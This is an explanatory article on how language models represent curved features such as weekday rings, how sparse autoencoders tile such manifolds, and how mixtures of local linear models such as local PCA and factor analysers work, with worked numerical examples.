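# Mixtures of local linear models for curved features in neural networks

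## What is a curved feature, and what does it mean to cover it with flat pieces?

A curved feature is a property of a neural network's input whose values correspond to internal states that lie along a curve or curved surface. The standard example is the day of the week, which several language models represent with states arranged in calendar order around a ring. A mixture of local linear models covers such a shape with flat pieces, as an atlas covers the globe with flat pages. Interest in these models comes from interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. The most common tools in that field look for features along single straight directions.

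### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, at each layer, holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most work on curved features uses activations from the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back to the vector.

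On the simplest account, every feature has one direction in this space. An activation is then a sum, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on the current token. Most strengths are zero on any one token, and because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the space has room for many more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this account the linear representation hypothesis. It underlies the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

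Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the linear representation hypothesis conflates two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A ring of weekdays violates only the first claim, since the network can still add the ring's contribution to those of other features and scale it up or down. Olah considered the second claim more fundamental and expected that most interpretability work would need little change if the first was false.

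### Manifolds, spans and charts

A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space near any of its points. A small stretch of a circle looks like a straight line, and a small patch of a sphere looks like a plane. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one (an angle), and a sphere has two (latitude and longitude). The linear span of a manifold is the smallest flat subspace that contains all of it, which is a plane for the circle and three-dimensional space for the sphere. The span can have a much higher dimension than the manifold itself. A helix has intrinsic dimension one but a three-dimensional span, and a curve that keeps twisting into new directions can have a span of any dimension.

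The tangent space at a point is the flat space that touches the manifold there and runs along it. On a circle of radius 1, the point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ) and the tangent line has the direction (−sin θ, cos θ), which turns as θ changes. The line approximates the circle well near the point where they touch. At 0.1 radians away (about 6 degrees), the gap between them is 0.005. One seventh of the way around the circle, where the next weekday would be, the gap is 0.38.

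In geometry, a chart assigns flat coordinates to one region of a manifold, and an atlas is a set of charts that covers the whole manifold, with rules for converting coordinates between charts. A circle needs at least two charts, because unrolling it onto a single line requires a cut, and neighbouring points on either side of the cut land at opposite ends of the line. A sphere also needs at least two. In models of activations, a chart is a flat piece with a centre and a few axes that serve as local coordinates. A collection of these pieces covers the shape but isn't an atlas unless it also has rules for converting coordinates between them.

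Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to look for these shapes. Given n activations with mean μ, it forms the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ and finds the eigenvectors of C. The first eigenvector is the direction along which the activations spread most, the second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The top k eigenvectors give the flat k-dimensional subspace that loses the least variance, so PCA estimates linear span rather than intrinsic dimension. A plot of the first two components also omits any variation along the others. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) showed that the weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B look like plain circles in the first two components but weave up and down through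 the third.

### The evidence from language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first reported those loops in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped similar SAE directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found rings for days and months. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly; Llama answered 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the ring, they moved the activation of the day token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

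According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this result shows that the circle is enough to produce the answer when the rest of the layer is averaged away, but not that the model ordinarily computes with it. The review also cites a competing explanation, in which a similar circle comes from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extended the list of curved features beyond calendar concepts. They filled sentence templates with different values of a concept, recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and ran PCA on these activations.

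| Concept | What the prompts varied | Prompts | Shape reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | day and time of day | 420 | circle |
| Colour | hex code of the colour | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Temperature | degrees Fahrenheit | 150 | line |
| Age | age in years | 99 | line |
| Year | the year in a date | 199 | helix |

"Line" in the last column means an open curve, which has two ends and no loop but can bend a great deal. To measure the effect of this bending, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances between activations at layer 28 of the same model with distances between the model's output distributions. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the fitted curve and 0.36 when they measured straight across.

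Both groups also steered the model, changing its activations as it ran to change its output. Bhalla and colleagues computed the average activation (the centroid) for each value or range of values of a concept, then moved in small straight steps from one centroid to the next. The probabilities of the day names changed smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues compared a path along the fitted curve with a straight line between distant days. Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but the straight line cut through the middle of the ring, and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

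Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days on the weekday ring are meaningful, as smooth outputs suggest, and mostly found that they are not. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B around the ring at layer 2, its behaviour barely changed near each day and switched quickly in between. The response was smooth only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output.

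They also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early" and "very late" push a day towards its neighbour on the ring, which would fit a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the push, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause equally in all seven days.

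A flat piece laid between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore probably describes positions that few inputs occupy. We don't yet know how far this applies to other concepts, because weekdays take only seven values and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

A count with 150 values is better evidence of a real curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a single twisting curve. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its linear span has about six dimensions.

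A linear probe, a regression that predicts the count from the activation, reached an R² of 0.985 on the same model. A linear readout can therefore work very well on data that lie on a curve, so a successful probe is poor evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the leading components, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced one count's average activation with another's inside the six-dimensional subspace, the model broke the line in a different place.

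Using six dimensions to represent a single number is a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would waste space, while a single line would have to be enormously long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. The counts instead lie on a curve folded into a few dimensions, and the folding shows up as ripples.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived similar ripples from the statistics of text. They assumed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and proved that word embeddings (vectors learned from such co-occurrences) must then follow waves. If x is the position in the year, scaled to run from −1 to 1, the coordinates come in pairs aₙcos(πnx) and aₙsin(πnx) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with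 the time between two words, the amplitudes are, up to a common factor and for many evenly spaced words,

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly the decay runs. The first pair draws a circle. The later pairs, which shrink as n grows, are the ripples. Even the calendar "circle" therefore has a span of more than two dimensions.

A model does not always calculate with the curves in its activations. It does in line breaking, where attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle but does not add by moving around it. Asked for six months after August, it computes 14 by ordinary base-10 addition and then maps 14 to February. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports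 that Qwen also compares numbers using linear representations, even though a curve is present.

No one has established that curved features are manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call the term "partly convention" and "partly hope", and adopt the strict definition only as a working assumption. Real activations are finite sets of noisy points, and a smooth curve through their averages is an interpolation. The activations may not form a manifold at all. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a finding that the token space of language models is a stratified manifold, a shape made of parts that can differ in dimension.

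### One flat subspace or many flat pieces

A linear method can handle a curve in two ways. The first is to find one flat subspace that contains the whole curve. Engels and colleagues are willing to call their rings linear in this sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. For an ideal weekday ring, two axes are enough for all seven days, and the angle in that plane gives the day. The drawback is that the subspace also contains points that are not on the curve, such as the empty middle of the ring and everything in the plane outside it. A rippled curve also needs a subspace with more axes than the feature has coordinates. The character count, for example, has one coordinate but needs six axes.

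Or it can cover the curve with many flat pieces. Each piece then needs only a centre and, for a curve, a single axis, and it stays close to the activations that occur. But the pieces share no coordinate system, so positions on Tuesday's piece and Friday's piece are measured along unrelated axes. Neither piece records that both belong to the same feature or how many days apart they are. SAEs can have a similar problem when many of their directions each respond to a small part of a curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling.

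In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) deliberately used flat pieces. They divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into between 1,000 and 32,000 overlapping regions, each with its own centroid and ten axes. Many regions made sense when the team inspected them, but broad concepts such as emotions spread over several neighbouring regions.

Two questions remain about any model built from pieces. The first is whether it keeps a curved feature whole, so that a person looking for "day of the week" finds one object with seven positions, or splits it into fragments that someone must reassemble, as SAEs tend to do. The second is what happens to an interpretation at the border between two pieces, where a small change in the activation can switch the centre and axes used to describe it.

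## How does a sparse autoencoder represent a curved feature?

In language models, an SAE usually represents a curved feature with many latents (the units of its dictionary). Each latent is active on only part of the curve, and together they reproduce its shape. Much of this follows from how SAEs compute and the loss they are trained to minimise.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder converts an activation x into a list of latent strengths,

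a = σ(Wx + b),

where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned list of offsets and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, with length 1, and c is an offset that all activations share. Training chooses W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

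The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a charge on the total strength, and λ sets its price.

In the standard version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths on each activation and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that the choice of σ also determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, while for TopK it is a wedge where the latent is stronger than competing latents.

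### Why latents divide up a circle

On a circle of radius 1 around the offset c, the strength of a latent at angle θ before the ReLU is p cos(θ − φ) + q, where φ is the angle at which it peaks. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the latent is active only on a single arc around φ. Lowering q shortens the arc.

Four latents can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly. Two axes span the circle's plane, and because latents are one-sided, each end of each axis needs its own. Adding more latents doesn't extend the span, but it lowers the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. With four latents, a point at 45 degrees to the axes needs two of them at a strength of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. With n evenly spaced latents, the penalty is highest for points midway between neighbours,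 where it equals 1/cos(π/n). This is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on this circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the directions spread out around the circle and each latent was active on its own arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the SAE had dozens.

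The same reasoning holds for any data. If two latents are active on a data point, a single latent aligned with that point gives the same reconstruction with less total strength. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses this to show that a wide enough dictionary has an optimal solution with one latent for every ray of data, where a ray is a straight line of points running out from c. Each point on a circle around c lies on its own ray, so dividing the circle among more latents always lowers the loss slightly. The result assumes that each activation has its ideal strength, which a trained encoder may not produce.

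*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) allows negative strengths as well as positive ones and finds the same preference, so one-sided latents are not its only cause. Suppose that the dictionary has s perpendicular directions that span an s-dimensional feature. The penalty shrinks every strength by λ, so the reconstruction falls short by λ along each axis and the total error has length λ√s. For each unit of strength, a new direction along the diagonal initially reduces the error term by λ√s, while the penalty increases by only λ. Adding this direction therefore lowers the loss whenever s is at least 2.

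### How many directions a small budget requires

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so this argument does not apply to them, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. Their second argument concerns geometry alone. Suppose that at most k latents can be active for a feature whose linear span has s dimensions. They asked how many directions N the dictionary needs if every point of the feature must lie within a distance ε of the flat subspace through some k of them. If k is at least s, then s directions are enough and the error is zero. If k is smaller,

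N ≥ C(t/ε)^((s−k)/k),

where t is the distance of the points from the origin and C is a constant that does not depend on ε.

For a circle of radius 1 with one active latent, s = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. A direct count gives 16 lines through the centre for an error of at most 0.1, and 158 for an error of at most 0.01. Twice as many latents are needed if they are one-sided, because each covers only half a line. The bound grows faster for larger spans. With s = 6 and k = 2, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100.

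The bound assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its span. A circle does this in its plane, but a curve that twists through six dimensions, such as the one that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, does not. Such a curve needs at most about 1/ε directions even with one active latent, so the bound overestimates how many it needs.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data and found that allowing too few active latents per input fragmented some features. They counted how many latents supplied 90% of the reconstruction of each feature. For features with 16-dimensional spans, halving the number of active latents per input from 64 to 32 raised the count from about 32 to 647. For features with four-dimensional spans, the count stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are twice the dimension of the span, because one-sided latents can cover both directions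 along an axis only in pairs.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues gave these outcomes names and definitions. An SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if there is one fixed group G of at most s latents such that

‖x − Σ aᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the latents in G and s is again the dimension of the linear span. The same few latents then handle the whole manifold, and their strengths serve as coordinates on it.

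The alternative is tiling, which takes two forms. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and is rarely active at the same time as the others, so the active latent changes along the manifold. Such a tile has less structure than a chart because it has only one direction and no centre. In dilution, several latents are active at every point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no group of s latents accounts for the whole manifold.

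Bhalla and colleagues also proved a theorem about when capture is possible. It has three conditions:

- Some group of exactly s latents has directions that span the same subspace as the manifold.
- No two directions in the dictionary have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, where μ < 1/(2s − 1).
- The reconstruction error is at most λ everywhere on the manifold (λ here is a tolerance, not the price in the loss).

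Under these conditions, the total strength of the latents outside the group is small, at most proportional to λ. Ignoring them adds an error of the same order, so the SAE captures the manifold to within an error proportional to λ.

The second condition requires absolute cosines below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 for a six-dimensional span. When 24 latents tile a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, far above the limit. Even the four-latent solution fails, because latents at opposite ends of an axis have a cosine of −1. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a procedure that picks directions one at a time, choosing whichever best matches what is still unexplained. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable dictionary allows capture, but not that training will find one.

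The definition is also strict for one-sided latents. Two of them can reach only the sector between their directions, so they can capture a full circle only if the offset c lies outside the circle. An SAE with four latents, one for each direction along the plane's two axes, would not count as capturing the circle, although most people would say it had found the right plane.

### A test on known manifolds

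Bhalla and colleagues built data with known manifolds to see which outcome training produces. They used eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Six variants of each gave 48 instances, which they rescaled to equal size and placed at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four instances, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million data points, with k ranging from 3 to 25.

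For each manifold, the researchers selected latents one at a time, always choosing the direction that explained the most remaining variation. They then scored the selected latents by how much of the manifold's variance a reconstruction from only those latents explained. A high score with s latents indicates capture. Scores were highest near k = 4 and fell on either side. With a smaller k, unrelated manifolds shared latents and each manifold was shattered. A larger k led to dilution, where many redundant latents were active at each point.

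It is surprising that the peak falls at a budget of four active latents. The 48 manifolds have spans of 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active latents. A budget of four leaves one latent per manifold, so even at the peak the autoencoder can capture the manifolds only partially. The test is also easier than a real network would be. The spans add up to 126 dimensions, so all 48 manifolds can fit in a 128-dimensional space without overlap, whereas a language model probably represents far more features than it has dimensions.

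### What happens in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The five were standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit across a batch instead of to each activation) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. The main analysis used SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the model's activations.

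None of this produced compact capture. When the team rebuilt the concept manifolds from a growing number of selected latents, the explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the dimension of the linear span. One-sided latents could explain needing twice as many latents as dimensions, but Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the span's dimension.

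Individual latents also responded differently along the manifolds. For days of the week, different latents dominated near different days. For temperature, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other.

The representation of years was more complicated. Some latents carried information about the decade, while others responded to the final digit and so were active for one year in every ten. A final-digit latent therefore covers many short stretches of the curve instead of a single one. Together, a decade latent and a final-digit latent could identify a year, as a row and a column identify a cell in a table. Someone who inspected only the final-digit latent would have little reason to connect it with a continuous scale of years.

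The latents together still preserve the manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs with different architectures, individual directions matched poorly, but the patterns of activation strengths on points from the same manifold matched well. A curve can be tiled in many equally good ways, which may explain why SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. Steering with a single latent can also be unreliable, perhaps because moving along one fixed direction soon leaves the curve.

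### Common curves and rare features

Tiling has another possible cost. The number of latents is limited, and those that divide up a common curve are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as an allocation problem. They ranked features by frequency and assumed that the i-th most common one occurs with probability pᵢ, proportional to i^−(1+α). They also assumed that an SAE with n latents on a feature has a loss of n^−β on it. With N latents in total, training would then minimise

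p₁n₁^−β + p₂n₂^−β + …, subject to n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

At the optimum, feature i's share of the latents is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, extra latents on a feature soon stop helping, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, this number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so a shrinking fraction of the latents goes to new features.

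A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly as more latents were used to represent it, and every other feature needed just one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on exponents that no one has measured directly. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, but this estimate assumes one latent per feature, which is the point in question. They measured a β of about 0.05 for synthetic spheres with six to eight dimensions. With these values, SAEs would be in the bad regime.

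But the points on these spheres were all the same distance from the centre. Real features also vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances. When the team sampled points at distances between 0.5 and 2, adding latents beyond about two per dimension of the span stopped improving the loss, and the SAEs learned a plain set of axes. The team thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

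The flat boundary of a ReLU latent is a likely reason for the difference. If an offset restricts the latent to a narrow arc at one distance from the centre, the latent is active on a wider arc further out and may be inactive closer in. JumpReLU latents, which the team also tested, have the same limitation. A TopK wedge can keep its shape at every distance, so the reassuring result may not hold for TopK SAEs.

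Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents divided up one low-dimensional manifold, each latent's direction should be nearly parallel to its neighbours' directions. They found few such latents in the Gemma SAEs. SAEs trained on the vision model Inception-v1 had many more, but these could be duplicates. The team left open whether SAEs waste latents on tiling in practice.

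### Regrouping latents afterwards

If an SAE has spread a curved feature over many latents, one could try to find those latents and study them as a group. Engels and colleagues found the rings for days and months by clustering latents with similar directions. But this method is unreliable, because latents that represent the same feature may not have similar directions. Latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, like the axes of a plane. Latents that tile it may also point in very different directions when they cover distant parts, and on a circle some point in opposite directions.

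Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together. Raw counts can mislead, because a latent that is active almost everywhere overlaps with everything, and two latents may coincide only because each tends to accompany a third. To separate direct from indirect links, they used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let uᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

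p(u) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ hᵢuᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others.

The signs of the couplings depend on how the SAE represents the manifold. Under capture, the latents are active together, so the couplings are positive. Under shattering, one latent's activity makes the others unlikely to be active, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. The method therefore groups latents by the absolute size of their couplings, and keeps a group if PCA indicates that its latents' activation strengths vary along only a few dimensions.

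The team compared five measures of similarity on the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the concepts most cleanly, while cosine similarity between directions failed to separate them. Nine latents are a small sample, however, and cosine similarity does sometimes work, as it did for Engels and colleagues. When applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the team had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error and imprecision scientific text describes.

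Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". A latent that responds to parts of several concepts blurs the boundaries between groups, and no later analysis can recover distinctions that the SAE's tiling has lost. Dilution, which the team found in Llama, also makes groups hard to separate because its couplings are mixed. Goodfire also doesn't consider regrouping the most efficient approach and is developing architectures that look for manifolds directly. Block-sparse featurisers train groups of directions together from the start, but *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that some manifolds still split across two blocks.

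## How does a mixture of local linear models work?

A mixture of local linear models divides data among several charts, each with its own centre and axes. The latents of an SAE all share one offset, whereas a chart can be centred anywhere in activation space. The axes are also already grouped by chart, so researchers don't have to group them afterwards. Researchers developed these models in the 1990s for speech, photographs and handwritten digits. The main versions differ in how they assign points to charts and what they assume about noise.

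### Local PCA

The simplest version clusters the data and runs PCA inside each cluster. Kambhatla and Leen, in *Fast Non-Linear Dimension Reduction*, did this in three steps:

1. Choose K centroids μ₁, …, μ_K by clustering, and assign each point x to the nearest one.
2. Run PCA on each cluster around its centroid, and keep the top R eigenvectors e₁, …, e_R as its axes.
3. Record the coordinates zⱼ = eⱼ · (x − μₖ) of each point.

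The cluster index k and the R coordinates z₁, …, z_R describe the point x. Its reconstruction is x̂ = μₖ + z₁e₁ + … + z_R e_R, and the error is the distance from x to the flat piece.

Kambhatla and Leen reduced recordings of vowels from 32 measurements to two coordinates. Ordinary PCA lost 0.60% of the signal (measured by squared length), and local PCA with 50 clusters lost 0.37%. The best five-layer neural network lost 0.55% and took 26 hours to train, compared with 24 minutes for local PCA. On photographs of faces, a network did better, with an error of 5.2% compared with 9.9% for the best local PCA. Local PCA's error fell to 0.09% when the team trained and tested on all 160 photographs, but this is weak evidence for the method because each of the 50 clusters held only about three photographs, and a chart with five axes can pass exactly through six points. Their later article, *Dimension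 Reduction by Local Principal Component Analysis* (1997), also found that local linear methods outperformed neural networks on speech and images.

Assigning points to the nearest centroid ignores the axes, so Kambhatla and Leen also tried assigning each point to the chart that reconstructs it best. This lowered the error on vowels to 0.31%. But a flat chart has no edges. A line that cuts across a circle meets it at two places, so one chart may reconstruct two separate arcs well and take points from both. In *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers*, Tipping and Bishop (1999) covered a hemisphere with 12 charts and found that some charts covered disconnected regions even in the best of 100 runs. On a ring of weekdays, such a chart could combine days from opposite sides of the week.

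### Mixtures of probabilistic PCA

Tipping and Bishop's solution was to turn PCA into a probability model, in which distance along a chart also has a cost. The model generates a data point as

x = μ + Wz + ε.

Here μ is the centre and z is a list of R coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The R columns of W are the loadings, the axes along which the data vary. The noise ε is also normal and has the same variance σ² in every direction. The points then form a Gaussian cloud with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.

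Fitting this model by maximum likelihood means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Tipping and Bishop proved that the solution recovers PCA:

W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ Q.

The columns of U are the top R eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. Q is an arbitrary rotation. The best value of σ² is the average of the eigenvalues that PCA discards.

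A mixture contains K of these models, each with its own centre, loadings and noise variance. The density of component k at x depends on the squared distance

E² = (t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_R²/λ_R) + E_rec²/σ²,

where tⱼ is the position of x along the j-th eigenvector, λⱼ is the variance there, and E_rec is the distance from x to the flat piece. Reconstruction-based local PCA uses only E_rec. The terms in brackets penalise points that lie on the plane but far from the centre, so a nearby chart can win even if it reconstructs the point less accurately.

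This locality usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Tipping and Bishop compared the mixture with reconstruction-based local PCA on six data sets. Local PCA generally had the lower error, as expected, since it minimises error directly. One exception was a set of oil pipeline measurements that form several separate clusters. Local PCA often found charts that spanned more than one cluster, and the mixture reconstructed the data better. The mixture's error rose less from training data to test data on five of the six data sets. When both methods compressed a photograph after training on its left half, the error on the right half was 5.7% for the mixture and 6.2% for local PCA.

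The spiral example is closer to the curves in language models. The spiral is a curve in three dimensions, and the mixture covers it with eight components that have one axis each. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood per point, which is the average logarithm of the model's density at the data points. This was −1.43 for the mixture and −2.72 for eight Gaussians with axes constrained to the coordinate axes. With only 100 training points, Gaussians with unrestricted covariances fitted the training data best (−1.47, against −1.65 for the mixture) but did worse on new points (−3.09 against −2.37). One axis per component was enough to follow the curve, and the extra freedom of unrestricted covariances led to overfitting.

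### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) relaxes the assumption of equal noise. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, gave each dimension of the data its own noise variance. Component k generates an activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

- x is the activation, a vector of d numbers.
- μₖ is the centroid of component k, also a vector of d numbers.
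- Wₖ is a d × R matrix whose columns are the loadings of component k.
- z holds the R local coordinates, again independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- ε is normal noise with covariance Ψ, a diagonal matrix that holds one variance for each dimension of x.

The points from component k therefore have covariance

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

The first term describes how dimensions vary together, and the second describes the noise in each dimension separately. The density of the whole mixture is

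p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, C_K),

where πₖ is the share of activations that come from component k, and the shares sum to 1. N(x | μ, C) is the Gaussian density,

N(x | μ, C) = (2π)^(−d/2) |C|^(−½) exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)),

in which |C| is the determinant of C and the π without a subscript is the usual constant.

Bayes' rule then gives the responsibility of component k, the probability that it produced x:

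rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x).

If component k did produce x, the local coordinates are still uncertain because of the noise. Their average value, the posterior mean, is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ).

The factor Ψ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy dimensions. The matrix in brackets is only R × R, so with ten axes the computer inverts a 10 × 10 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows.

Several versions of the model are in use. *Parsimonious Mixtures of Matrix Variate Bilinear Factor Analyzers* (2019) lists the three below and a wider family of eight, some of which also share loadings between components.

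| Model | Covariance of component k | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of probabilistic PCA (Tipping and Bishop) | WₖWₖᵀ + σₖ²I | equal in all directions, separate for each component |
| MFA (Ghahramani and Hinton) | WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ | separate for each dimension, shared by all components |
| MFA (McLachlan and Peel) | WₖWₖᵀ + Ψₖ | separate for each dimension and component |

It's unclear which kind of noise suits neural networks. Tipping and Bishop showed that rotating the data only rotates a probabilistic PCA solution, while rescaling individual dimensions only rescales a factor analysis solution. A language model's features need not line up with single entries of the activation vector, which favours a model that treats all directions alike. But an MFA can treat a few unusually noisy entries as noise instead of using an axis for them. Shafran and colleagues used the version with shared noise for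 language models.

All three use far fewer parameters than unrestricted Gaussians. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters per component, compared with 40,960 for ten loadings.

### An example with two components

Suppose activations lie near a circle of radius 2 in the plane, and two components cover its right and top parts. Component 1 has its centroid at (2, 0) and a vertical loading (0, 1). Component 2 has its centroid at (0, 2) and a horizontal loading (1, 0). Each has a share of ½, and the noise variance is 0.25 in both dimensions. Each component therefore has a variance of 1.25 along its loading and 0.25 across it.

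Take the activation x = (1.8, 1.0). It is displaced from the first centroid by (−0.2, 1.0), so its squared distance, scaled by the variances, is 0.04/0.25 + 1/1.25 = 0.96. For the second centroid the displacement is (1.8, −1.0) and the scaled distance is 3.24/1.25 + 1/0.25 = 6.59. The determinants and shares are equal and cancel, which leaves

r₁ = e^(−0.48) / (e^(−0.48) + e^(−3.30)) = 0.94

and r₂ = 0.06. The local coordinate on component 1 is ẑ₁ = (1 + 4)⁻¹ × 4 × 1.0 = 0.8, and on component 2 it is 1.44. These numbers measure positions along perpendicular axes, so comparing them directly would be meaningless.

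Component 1 reconstructs the activation as (2, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.8), and component 2 as (1.44, 2). Weighting the two by their responsibilities gives (1.97, 0.87), which is 0.21 from x.

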